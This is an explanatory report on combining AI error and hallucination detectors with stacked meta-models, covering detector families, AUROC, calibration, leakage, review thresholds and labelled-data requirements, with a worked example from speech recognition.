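# Stacked meta-models that combine error detectors: training data and correlated outputs

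## Error detectors and the ways to combine them

An error detector is any method that scores how likely each output of an AI system is to be wrong or harmful. A detector that runs while the system is in use is called a monitor. A stacked meta-model is a statistical model that combines the scores of several detectors into one estimate of the probability that an output is wrong. Engineers need detectors because many AI mistakes look like correct work. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce an invented citation as fluently as a real one, an error researchers call a hallucination. People cannot check every output by hand, so they use detectors to pick out the outputs to block or review.

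A system's stated confidence does not detect errors well enough. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey monitors for the neural networks that interpret sensor data in cars, drones and surgical robots, and warn that these networks can be wrong with high confidence. They distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the monitored model, from external monitors, which work independently of it. A similar distinction applies to detectors for language models.

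### Four families of detector for language models

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts detectors by the signal they use: token probabilities, agreement among repeated outputs, internal states, and the model's assessment of its own answer. Other researchers include assessment by a second model in the last group.

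A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Token-probability detectors turn these probabilities into a score. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use either the geometric mean of the probabilities in an answer or the smallest of them. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.2. In a long answer, a single doubtful token, such as one digit of a date, has little effect on the mean but still lowers the minimum. Another score is entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada, where the next word is "raise"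 with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. The entropy is about 0.9 in natural logarithms, and it drops to about 0.4 if a single word has probability 0.9. These scores take almost no computation, but many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

Agreement detectors put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and compare the answers. The simplest version counts exact matches, so it penalises harmless rephrasing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. The grouping is done by a separate language-inference model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another. If eight of ten answers share one meaning and two share another, the entropy is 0.50, against a maximum of 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. The method needs only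 the text of the answers, but it multiplies the compute used for generation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the numbers that its layers compute as it writes. The intuition, according to Kang and colleagues, is that the internal states for hallucinated and factual answers tend to occupy different regions, which a classifier can separate. Probes require full access to the model and, unlike most detectors in the other families, labelled examples of their own, which complicates training a meta-model on top of them.

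The judge is a language model that is given the question and the proposed answer and rates the answer. Bouchard and Chauhan have it rate the answer as correct, uncertain or incorrect, which they score as 1, 0.5 and 0. The judge may be the model that wrote the answer or a different one.

In this report, a high score always means "probably an error". Most of this literature instead reports confidence, where a high number means "probably correct". Subtracting either number from one gives the other.

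### Measuring a detector

Measuring error detectors requires labels, which are verdicts from a trusted source on whether each output was an error. To get labels, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, ran generated code against test cases, checked single claims in long answers against Wikipedia, and had a language model compare short answers with reference answers. Two people then independently labelled 400 of the short answers. They agreed with each other on 97.5%, and one agreed with the language model on 98.8% and the other on 96.2%. The language model's labels for short answers were therefore about as good as human ones, though answers are easier to label when there is a reference answer.

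The detector flags an output when its score is above a threshold. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 outputs. Merck Manuals' *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* explains that doctors lay out diagnostic test results in the same two-by-two form.

| | Error | Correct output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Detector does not flag it | 30 | 855 | 885 |
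| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of outputs that are errors, is 10%. The detection rate is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. In medicine, the detection rate is called sensitivity, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate as well as on these two rates. In the table, 61% of flags are right. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector would flag 7 errors and about 50 correct outputs per thousand, so only 12% of its flags would be right.

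Both rates change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random error scores higher than a random correct output. For example, if three errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and three correct outputs score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false alarm rate of 1%, and low rates like this are often the ones that matter for a monitor.

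A detector is well calibrated when the risks it assigns match how often errors occur. Among outputs assigned a 20% risk, about a fifth should be errors. A detector can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated, because halving all its scores halves every assigned risk without changing the AUROC.

### Three detectors as a running example

Suppose a language model answers factual questions and three detectors score its answers. Detector A uses the token probabilities of the answer. Detector B uses agreement among repeated samples. Detector C is a different language model that judges the answer. A and B both use signals from the answering model, whereas C adds knowledge from outside it.

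In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives them high token probability, then predicts which kind of detector has a usable signal in each case.

| Wrong answer | A: token probability | B: agreement | C: different model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies, low probability | signal | signal | signal |
| Varies, high probability | none | signal | signal |
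| Repeats, low probability | signal | none | signal |
| Repeats, high probability | none | none | signal |

The bottom row covers, for example, a popular misconception that the model learned from its training data. Neither A nor B can detect it, and adding a second token-probability detector or more samples would not help. C can detect it if its own training data did not contain the same misconception.

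C adds a separate source of evidence to A and B, but this doesn't make it the most accurate detector overall. Chauhan tested three answering models on four sets of questions and compared the best detector of each kind. On trivia questions with the small model Llama-3-8B, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.84, agreement 0.81 and token probability 0.79. With GPT-4o, a larger model, all three lay between 0.65 and 0.68. He picked the best detectors on the same data, so the figures are somewhat too high for all three kinds. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier found judges far behind. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge scored 0.51 and the best agreement detector 0.88, but their judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both weak by current standards.

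All three kinds of detector miss some errors. On 500 questions that have no answer, Chauhan found that the best detector of each kind scored between 0.48 and 0.59, which is close to chance. This was because the models often gave confident, repeatable fabrications and the judges lacked the same knowledge. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B also fell to chance on these questions, while one on a middle layer kept a weak signal.

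### Fixed rules for combining scores

The simplest ways to combine detectors use no learned weights. Under the "any" rule, the system flags an output if at least one detector flags it. Under the "all" rule, every detector must flag it, and under majority vote, more than half must. These rules use only whether each detector's score passes its threshold. Averaging uses the scores themselves, and the system flags an output if their mean exceeds a threshold.

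Suppose five detectors each flag 1% of correct outputs and 30% of errors, and are independent given the truth. Among correct outputs, a false alarm from one detector then doesn't change the chance of a false alarm from another, and the same holds for detections among errors. The "any" rule leaves a correct output unflagged with probability 0.99⁵, or 0.951, so its false alarm rate is 4.9%. Its detection rate is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The "all" rule raises one false alarm in ten billion correct outputs and detects 0.24% of errors. Majority vote detects 16% of errors at a false alarm rate of 0.001%. Radiopaedia's *sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* gives the same formulas for two medical tests, multiplying the specificities for "or" and the sensitivities for "and".

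Part of the "any" rule's gain in detection, from 30% to 83%, comes from accepting nearly five times as many false alarms. A single detector would also catch more errors if its threshold were lowered until it flagged 4.9% of correct outputs. A fair comparison therefore sets the thresholds so that every method has the same false alarm rate. For the "any" rule to have a 1% rate, each of the five detectors may flag only 0.2% of correct outputs, since 1 − 0.998⁵ is about 0.01. If each still detects 15% of errors at that stricter threshold, the rule detects 56%, still well above 30%. Majority vote permits looser thresholds, since it flags only 0.9% of correct outputs when each detector flags 10%.

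These figures hold only if the detectors are independent. If the five detectors were copies of one another, the "any" rule would have a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%, the same as one detector alone. Setting the combined threshold from data is safer. For the "any" rule, this means putting the scores on a common scale, taking the highest of the five for each output labeled "correct", and choosing the threshold that 1% of these maxima exceed. With 1,000 correct outputs, only ten maxima exceed the threshold, so its value is uncertain.

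Kittler, Hatef and colleagues showed in *On Combining Classifiers* (1998) that the common fixed rules follow from one framework. If the classifiers' inputs are independent given the truth, the right procedure is to multiply their evidence, but then one classifier that gives a near-zero probability can override all the others. If each classifier also shifts the prior probabilities only slightly, the product reduces to a sum, which amounts to averaging. This second assumption is rarely realistic, yet the sum rule did best in their experiments, one of which verified people's identities from face and voice. Their explanation is that errors in the individual probability estimates affect a sum less than a product.

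Averaging can give a wrong answer and a correct one the same score. In the running example, suppose that the answering model repeats a misconception with full confidence. A and B each score it 0.05 and C scores it 1, so the average is 0.37. For a correct answer to a hard question, A might score 0.5, B 0.6 and C 0, which also averages 0.37. Two of the three scores come from the answering model, and an equal average doesn't correct for that. Bouchard and Chauhan instead tune the weights on labelled answers, which is already a step towards a meta-model.

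### Overall correlation and error correlation

Across a batch of errors and correct outputs, the scores of A and C are usually correlated simply because both detectors tend to score errors high and correct outputs low. This is overall correlation. It is partly a sign of quality, because two perfect detectors would agree on every output.

Error correlation is the correlation between two detectors' scores, measured separately among errors and among correct outputs. Among errors, it shows whether both detectors give low scores to the same ones and so miss them. Among correct outputs, it shows whether both give high scores to the same ones and so share false alarms. If the detectors are independent given the truth, their error correlation is zero, even though their overall correlation may be substantial.

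The detector in the table of counts misses 30 of 100 errors. If a second detector had the same detection rate and were independent of the first given the truth, both would miss about 9 of the 100. If the two detectors missed exactly the same errors, both would miss all 30. A and B both miss errors that the answering model makes confidently and repeatedly. Kittler and colleagues conceded that independence given the truth may be unrealistic in many situations, but defended it as a workable approximation.

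### The origin of stacking

Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 in *Stacked Generalization*, where he proposed training a second learner on the predictions that several first-level learners make about examples held out from their training. The usual practice was to estimate each candidate's accuracy on held-out data and keep only the best. Wolpert called this "winner-takes-all" and showed that it is a special case of stacking. He also admitted that choosing the second-level learner and its inputs was still "black art". In 1996, Leo Breiman applied stacking to regression, using non-negative weights to combine regression trees of different sizes, and linear regressions with different numbers of variables. Ting and Witten (1999) then addressed the two choices Wolpert had left open, focusing on classification, which includes error detection.

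## How a stacked meta-model learns a risk score

To train a stacked meta-model, developers collect outputs of the AI system, run every detector on each output and obtain a label for each output, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. They put the results in a table with one row per output. In the running example, each row holds the scores of detectors A (token probability), B (agreement among samples) and C (a different model as judge), followed by the label. Developers then use the table to fit a function that takes the three scores and returns a risk score.

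### Preparing the table

The developers split the rows before they fit anything. They train the meta-model on most of the rows and use smaller parts to calibrate it, set the review threshold and run the final test.

Related rows have to stay in the same part. Ten answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so if some of them train the meta-model and others test it, the test result is too high. *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner* (Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022), a guide for epidemiologists, gives this rule for repeated measurements on one person. It also advises keeping the share of rare events equal across the parts. With 20 errors among 1,000 outputs, a random tenth of the rows has about a 12% chance of containing no errors.

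The detectors' scores are on different scales, so the developers standardise them. They subtract the detector's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. One answer in the running example might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Detector | Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: token probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| B: agreement | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
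| C: judge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The means and standard deviations used to standardise the scores come from the training rows only and stay fixed afterwards. Standardising doesn't change the predictions of a plain logistic regression, because fitting adjusts the weights to match the units. It matters when the fitting procedure penalises large weights, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its score.

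### Out-of-fold scores and leakage

A, B and C need no labelled examples, so their scores on the training rows are typical of their scores on new outputs. A probe on a model's internal states does need labelled examples. If it learns from the same rows that later train the meta-model, its scores will look far better on those rows than on new outputs, a problem called leakage.

In an extreme case, a probe reads 4,096 numbers per output, as many as each layer of Llama-3-8B produces for a token, and trains on 1,000 labelled outputs. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. So the probe can reach an AUROC of 1 on its own training rows without learning anything useful. In the meta-model's table, the probe's column then matches the label column exactly, and the best fit puts almost all the weight on the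 probe instead of A, B and C. On new outputs, such a probe performs at chance, and so does the meta-model. If the probe has some real skill, the problem is milder, but the meta-model still gives it too much weight and produces risk scores too close to 0 and 1.

Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2024) point to the same effect in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*. They combine regression models of increasing size, each containing all the terms of the smaller ones, which allows exact analysis. The largest model always fits the training data best, so choosing the weights on that data gives it all the weight, however badly it overfits.

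The remedy is to train the meta-model only on out-of-fold scores. For example, the developers can split 1,000 training rows into five folds of 200. They train a probe on four folds, score the fifth with it, and repeat until every fold has been scored. Each row then has a score from a probe that was not trained on its label. *Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) describes this construction for any number of first-level models. Once the meta-model's weights are fixed, the developers discard the five probes and train a new one on all 1,000 rows for deployment. The tutorial *Super Learner* (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026) includes this step.

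The final probe is trained on 1,000 rows, while the probes that produced the out-of-fold scores were trained on 800. The final probe is usually a little better than those probes, so the meta-model gives it slightly too little weight. Using more folds narrows the gap but takes more computation. According to Phillips and colleagues, the number of folds is usually between 2 and 20, with more for smaller datasets.

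Developers with plenty of labels can train the probe on half the rows and the meta-model on the other half. This is simpler, but each model learns from only half the labels.

Selection steps that use the labels are a less obvious source of leakage. If a team tries thirty prompts for the judge and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the training rows, some of that prompt's lead is luck, but the meta-model weights the judge as if the whole lead were real. The same happens when a team uses the labels to decide which detectors to include. Phillips and colleagues therefore put every selection step that uses the labels inside the folds, so that each fold repeats the selection without its held-out rows.

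### The logistic meta-model

The standard meta-model is a logistic regression, which computes the risk score p from the standardised scores z₁, z₂ and z₃:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃)))

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each detector's score affects the risk, and the intercept b sets the risk when all three scores are average. The sum b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ is the log-odds of an error, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. The formula converts this sum into a probability p between 0 and 1.

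Suppose training produces b = −3 and weights of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.1 for C. The answer in the table above has standardised scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so its log-odds are −3 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.55 = −0.75, and its risk is 1/(1 + exp(0.75)), or 0.32. If the judge's label had been "incorrect" instead of "uncertain", the risk would have been 0.65. With a label of "correct", it would have been 0.11. An answer with average scores has a risk of 1/(1 + exp(3)), or 0.05.

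The weights also show how each detector's score affects the odds of an error. Raising C's score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by exp(1.1), or 3.0. The factor is 2.2 for A and 1.6 for B. These factors are only as reliable as the weights, which become unstable when two detectors measure nearly the same thing.

Training finds the weights that minimise the log loss over the training rows. For a row with risk score p, the log loss is −ln p if the output was an error and −ln(1 − p) if it was correct. A risk score of 0.32 gives a loss of 1.14 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. The loss is much larger for confident mistakes, such as 4.6 for an error with a risk score of 0.01.

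Log loss rewards accurate probabilities. If 32% of the outputs in a group with identical detector scores are errors, and the meta-model assigns each output the risk p, the average loss is −0.32 ln p − 0.68 ln(1 − p). Its derivative is zero where 0.32/p = 0.68/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.32, so the loss is lowest when the assigned risk equals the true error frequency. Minimizing log loss in a logistic regression without a penalty also makes the average risk score over the training rows equal the share of errors among them.

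Other losses are possible. The software package that Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez use minimises squared error by default but can also maximise the AUROC directly. They recommend log-likelihood loss (another name for log loss) for calibrated probabilities, and the AUROC when only the ranking matters. However, Phillips and colleagues note that models trained on log loss sometimes reach a higher AUROC than models trained to maximise it.

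### Calibration, threshold and final test

After fitting the meta-model, the developers check its calibration on rows it was not trained on. They group the outputs by risk score and compare each group's average score with its actual error rate. A logistic meta-model's scores can be right on average but wrong in parts of the range, for example if the actual risk levels off at high detector scores while the predicted risk keeps rising. Boosted-tree meta-models are often overconfident.

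A common correction fits a second logistic regression to the held-out rows, with the log-odds of the risk score p as its only input. The new log-odds are a + c · ln(p/(1 − p)). A slope c below 1 makes overconfident scores less extreme. With a = 0 and c = 0.7, a risk of 0.99 becomes 0.96. Because the correction has only two parameters, it needs fewer labels than the meta-model.

Because errors are rare, developers sometimes add extra ones to the training rows, and the intercept b then needs a separate adjustment. If half of the training rows are errors but only 5% of outputs in use are, the predicted log-odds of an error are too high by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Subtracting that amount from b corrects them if the added errors are a representative sample of all errors.

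A calibrated risk score makes it possible to derive the review threshold from costs. Let M be the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a needless review. If the system releases an output with risk p, the expected cost is pM. If it sends the output to a reviewer who would catch any error, the expected cost is (1 − p)R. Review is the cheaper option when pM > (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

p > R / (R + M)

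If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, so the answer with a risk of 0.32 goes to a reviewer. If a missed error is only twice as bad, the threshold is about 0.33, and the same answer doesn't go to a reviewer because its risk is just below that.

Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch a fraction d of the errors they see, a review prevents an expected loss of only pdM, and the threshold becomes R/(R + dM). If M = 19R and reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers and don't know these costs. For them, the sensible threshold is the one at which the riskiest outputs fill the reviewers' time.

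The formula gives the right threshold only if the risk scores are accurate. If every score were half of what it should be, a threshold of 0.05 would let through outputs with a true risk of up to 0.10. Developers therefore also test thresholds on a separate set of labelled rows. For each threshold, they multiply the number of missed errors by M and the number of needless reviews by R, then add the two results. They pick the threshold with the lowest total.

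The final test uses rows that were not used in any earlier step, including the choice of detectors and prompts. Phillips and colleagues recommend treating the stack as one candidate alongside each of the models it combines, and keeping whichever has the lowest held-out loss. This guards against deploying a stack that is worse than one of its component models. Developers who choose a candidate this way need fresh rows to test it.

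### Choosing the meta-learner

Logistic regression is additive on the log-odds scale, so a given increase in C's score raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the scores from A and B. As the previous section showed, a simple average can't separate a confidently repeated misconception (scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 1) from a correct answer to a hard question (0.5, 0.6 and 0). The weights from the worked case barely separate them, giving risks of 0.08 and 0.09. If C had a weight of 2, the risks would be 0.29 and 0.05, but C's mistakes would also have more effect on every other output.

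A decision tree can treat this pattern separately. It splits the training rows by score thresholds, such as C above 0.75 and A below 0.1, and assigns each final group, or leaf, the share of errors among its rows. Random forests average many trees, and boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to what the earlier ones got wrong. All three methods can represent interactions, in which the meaning of one detector's score depends on another's. Logistic regression can also represent a chosen interaction if the developers add a product such as z₁z₃ as an extra input, which adds one weight.

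A more flexible meta-model needs more labelled errors. Suppose a tree with 16 leaves is trained on 1,000 rows, 50 of which are errors. The average leaf then holds about 60 rows and three errors, which gives an estimated risk of 5% with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The estimates are even less reliable because the splits were selected to fit these same rows. The logistic meta-model estimates only four numbers from all 1,000 rows.

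Regularisation further reduces the flexibility of a linear meta-model by adding a penalty to the log loss. The L2 penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the L1 penalty is λ times the sum of their absolute values. Developers choose λ by cross-validation, using the same rotation of folds that produces out-of-fold scores. The two penalties differ most when detectors are near-copies. If two copies should have a combined weight of 0.8, the L2 penalty is 0.64λ when one copy has all the weight and 0.32λ when they share it equally, so L2 spreads the weight. The L1 penalty is 0.8λ either way, so the split depends on small differences in fit, and L1 often sets one weight to exactly zero. The textbook advice in *Ensembles of Models* is to prefer L1 because it removes candidates from a stack whose members tend to be highly correlated.

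Another option is to forbid negative weights. Breiman first tried an L2 constraint on his stacked regressions, then settled on non-negative weights because they performed best. According to Chen and colleagues, he argued that non-negative weights that sum to one keep the combined prediction between the lowest and highest individual predictions. He left out the sum-to-one requirement because it made little difference. For error detectors, a higher score always indicates a higher risk of error, so non-negative weights also ensure that an increase in any detector's score never lowers the combined risk score.

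Breiman's finding does not carry over fully to classification. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten fitted a linear meta-model with and without the non-negativity constraint on its weights and found nearly the same error rates. They still preferred non-negative weights because these are easier to interpret.

They also compared four meta-learners on ten datasets. The first-level models were a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the benchmark was whichever of the three did best in cross-validation. The linear meta-model beat the benchmark on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. A decision-tree meta-model beat it on only three. Four of the datasets have two classes, as error detection does. The error rates on those four, in percent, were as follows.

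| Dataset | Examples | Best single model | Linear | Tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 368 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Credit | 690 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Euthyroid | 3,163 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Coding | 20,000 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 21.2 |

The differences on the two small datasets, Horse and Credit, are within or close to the margin of error, since the benchmark's standard errors were 1.6 and 1.2 points respectively. On the largest dataset, every meta-learner beat the best single model, and the linear one still did best. Across all ten datasets, the linear meta-learner's gains were statistically significant only on the four largest, which Ting and Witten attribute to more accurate cross-validation estimates.

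The linear meta-model beat the benchmark on nine datasets when it received the first-level models' class probabilities, but on only five when it received just their predicted classes. This is a reason to stack detectors' scores rather than their yes-or-no flags.

These results fit only part of what Wolpert expected. He argued that more sophisticated meta-learners should improve on simple ones such as averaging, but he also thought that smooth, global ones would do well, and a single decision tree is neither. Ting and Witten didn't test boosting or random forests, which average out much of a single tree's instability, so their comparison doesn't settle how well flexible meta-learners perform in general. A team with thousands of labelled errors can fit both simple and flexible meta-learners and choose the one with the lowest held-out log loss. With few labelled errors, regularised logistic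 regression is the better default.

### What theory guarantees

The best-known guarantee for stacking is the oracle result of van der Laan and colleagues, who call their version of stacking the super learner. The oracle is an imaginary developer who knows the true distribution of outputs and errors and picks the best possible weights. The result compares the excess loss of the learned weights with that of the oracle's weights, where excess loss means expected squared error above that of the best conceivable predictor. With n labelled outputs and V folds, for any δ > 0,

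excess loss (learned) ≤ (1 + δ) × excess loss (oracle) + C(δ) · V · ln(n) / n

C(δ) depends on δ but not on n. As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the learned weights become as good as the oracle's. The oracle could put all the weight on one detector, so with enough data the stack is at least as good as the best single detector.

The proof assumes that the outputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the loss is bounded. It also assumes that the weights come from a finite grid whose size grows no faster than some power of n, which is a mild condition in practice. *Accurate cancer phenotype prediction with AKLIMATE, a stacked kernel learner*, a paper on genomic data, extends the result to the log loss used in classification, again assuming the loss is bounded. Log loss has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as the risk score for a real error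 approaches zero. Limiting risk scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 caps the loss at 6.9, which satisfies the assumption.

The guarantee is weak for small samples. With ten folds and 500 labelled outputs, V · ln(n)/n is 0.12. If 5% of outputs are errors, a meta-model that ignores the detectors and always predicts 0.05 has an expected squared error of 0.0475, so even a perfect meta-model could reduce the error by at most 0.0475. Unless C(δ) is well below 1, the bound therefore allows the stack to do worse than this constant prediction. With 50,000 labelled outputs, the term is 0.002. The guarantee also assumes one fixed distribution, which is a strong assumption for a deployed AI system because its users and inputs change.

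Chen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower case. The oracle result allows the stack to merely match the best model, but they show that stacking has strictly lower expected error, at any sample size, than the single model a standard selection criterion would pick. Their theorem applies to a sequence of least-squares regressions in which each model contains the previous one and adds at least three terms, with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise of known variance. The gain comes from shrinkage, because selecting one model keeps all its terms in full, while the stack scales down what each successive model adds, and scales down later additions more. Their lower bound on the gain is largest when the signal is weak and the sample is small.

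Error detectors don't meet these conditions. A judge's score is not a larger version of a token-probability score, and labels are 0 or 1 rather than measurements with Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues also choose the weights with their own penalised criterion instead of cross-validation. They expect shrinkage to play some part in other settings, but suggest that the benefit there comes from combining models that capture different aspects of the data. Whether a particular set of detectors does this has to be tested.

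### An example from speech recognition

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, carried out most of this procedure for Whisper large v3, a speech-recognition model that sometimes writes fluent text with no basis in the audio. Human annotators had checked 3,611 of its transcriptions of real speech and marked 858 (24%) as hallucinations.

The researchers stacked two detectors, both of which need training. The text detector is a boosted-tree model that uses measures such as the word error rate, computed by comparing Whisper's transcript with a correct reference transcript. The internal detector is a neural network that reads the sequence of internal states of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text. For tuning by cross-validation, they made five folds that balanced the hallucination rate and the audio duration, and they kept each speaker's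 recordings in the same fold. They also used five folds to produce out-of-fold scores for the meta-model.

The meta-model received the two detectors' hallucination probabilities and the duration of the audio in seconds. Duration was an input because the detectors did well on recordings of different lengths. The internal detector's detection rate rose to 75% on recordings longer than eight seconds, while the text detector did best on those between three and eight seconds, at 80%.

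The next table shows the test set results. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

| | Text detector | Internal detector | Logistic meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 54.4% | 58.1% | 71.0% |
| Detection rate | 74.1% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| F1 | 62.8% | 62.1% | 68.3% |
| AUROC | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The meta-model caught fewer hallucinations than either detector, but it also raised fewer false alarms. For every 100 hallucinations, it found 66 and raised 27 false alarms. The text detector found 74 and raised 62, and the internal detector found 67 and raised 48. F1 depends on the chosen thresholds, so AUROC is the safer comparison. The meta-model's AUROC is 0.022 higher than the text detector's.

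The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, Jasiński and colleagues report an F1 of 65.5% and an AUROC of 0.876 for the internal detector on the same test set. Stacking added 2.8 points of F1 over that result, compared with 5.5 over the other baseline. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a gain of 2.8 points could partly be chance.

Decision trees and random forests as meta-models did not improve F1 over logistic regression. The researchers had expected duration to guide the choice between the two detectors, but the decision tree used it mainly for borderline cases near its leaves. A more flexible model did help on the first level, where boosted trees reached an F1 of 62.8% from the text measures alone, compared with 48.7% for logistic regression. More flexible meta-models probably did not help because the boosted trees had already captured the interactions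 among the text measures, leaving the meta-model with two informative probabilities and a roughly additive relation between them.

The stack can't serve as a monitor, however, because its text detector needs a correct transcript of the audio, which nobody has when Whisper is in use. Without reference transcripts, the best text detector's F1 fell to 37.7%. The internal detector needs no transcript and is the only model in the table that could run during deployment.

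## How much labelled data the meta-model needs

Suppose a team adds two more detectors alongside A, B and C, and 2% of the language model's answers are wrong. If reviewers label 1,000 random answers, the meta-model will have about 980 correct answers to learn from but only about 20 errors.

### Why errors are the scarce quantity

A rough formula shows how much each kind of label contributes. For a detector with a standardised score and a fairly small weight, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√m, where

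m = (errors × correct outputs) / (errors + correct outputs)

With 50 errors and 50 correct outputs, m is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. Increasing the correct outputs to 2,450 raises m to 49 and reduces the standard error to 0.14. Another 2,450 correct outputs would make almost no difference, because m cannot exceed the number of errors. Adding 50 errors instead would reduce the standard error to 0.10. The formula assumes that the detectors' scores are uncorrelated, and correlated detectors need more data.

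Medical statisticians have the same problem with rare diseases. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* defines the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome as the smaller of the two outcome counts. It is easy to count all the patients instead. In *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, researchers planned for ten patients per variable and analysed 115. Only 18 had the outcome, so a six-variable model had three events per variable.

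### Ten errors per weight

The best-known rule for logistic regression requires at least ten events per variable. Events are the examples in the rarer class, here the errors, and variables are the weights to be fitted, not counting the intercept. A meta-model that combines five detectors, with one weight each, therefore needs at least 50 labelled errors. At a base rate of 2%, a team can expect to find 50 errors among 2,500 random outputs. The actual number varies by chance, so the team would need to label about 3,100 outputs to be 95% sure of finding at least 50.

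The number of weights includes every weight the team considers, even those it later drops. Riley, Ensor and colleagues stress this in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* because a search through many candidates overfits even if the final model is small. If a team tries 30 detectors and keeps the best five, the rule requires 300 errors, or 15,000 random outputs. An interaction between two detectors adds one more weight.

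The rule of ten events per variable goes back to simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1996, which found no major problems at ten or more. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares that study with two later ones whose results differed. One found serious problems mainly at two to four events per variable, and the other found substantial problems even above ten.

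Van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets each, to explain the disagreement. Much of the disagreement came from separation, which occurs when some weighted sum of the inputs perfectly divides the events from the non-events. The log loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. Earlier researchers had discarded separated datasets but used different criteria to identify them, and even a few such datasets could dominate the results.

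Without separation, the bias was modest. In simulations with two variables, the estimated weights were on average 8.4% too large at 6 to 10 events per variable and 2.9% too large at 20 to 30. The bias also depended on the total sample size and the strength of the true effects, which a fixed ratio leaves out. A small penalty known as Firth's correction removed almost all of the bias and kept the weights finite under separation. Van Smeden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for any events-per-variable rule is weak.

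Regularisation also keeps weights finite, but it doesn't remove the need for data. Riley and colleagues point out that developers estimate the strength of the penalty from the same small dataset they use to fit the model. When a model looks excellent by chance, the estimated penalty tends to be too weak, which makes regularisation least reliable when overfitting is most severe.

### The Riley formula

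Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replaced the fixed ratio with a calculation based on how well the model should predict. Their main formula, as restated in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, is

n = p / ((S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of labelled outputs and p is the number of weights considered, excluding the intercept. S is the target shrinkage factor, by which developers would have to multiply the differences in the model's log-odds to make them fit new data. The usual target, 0.9, means that the differences are about 10% too large.

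R² is the Cox-Snell value that developers expect the model to reach on new data. It measures how much the detectors reduce the log loss:

R² = 1 − exp(−2(L₀ − L₁))

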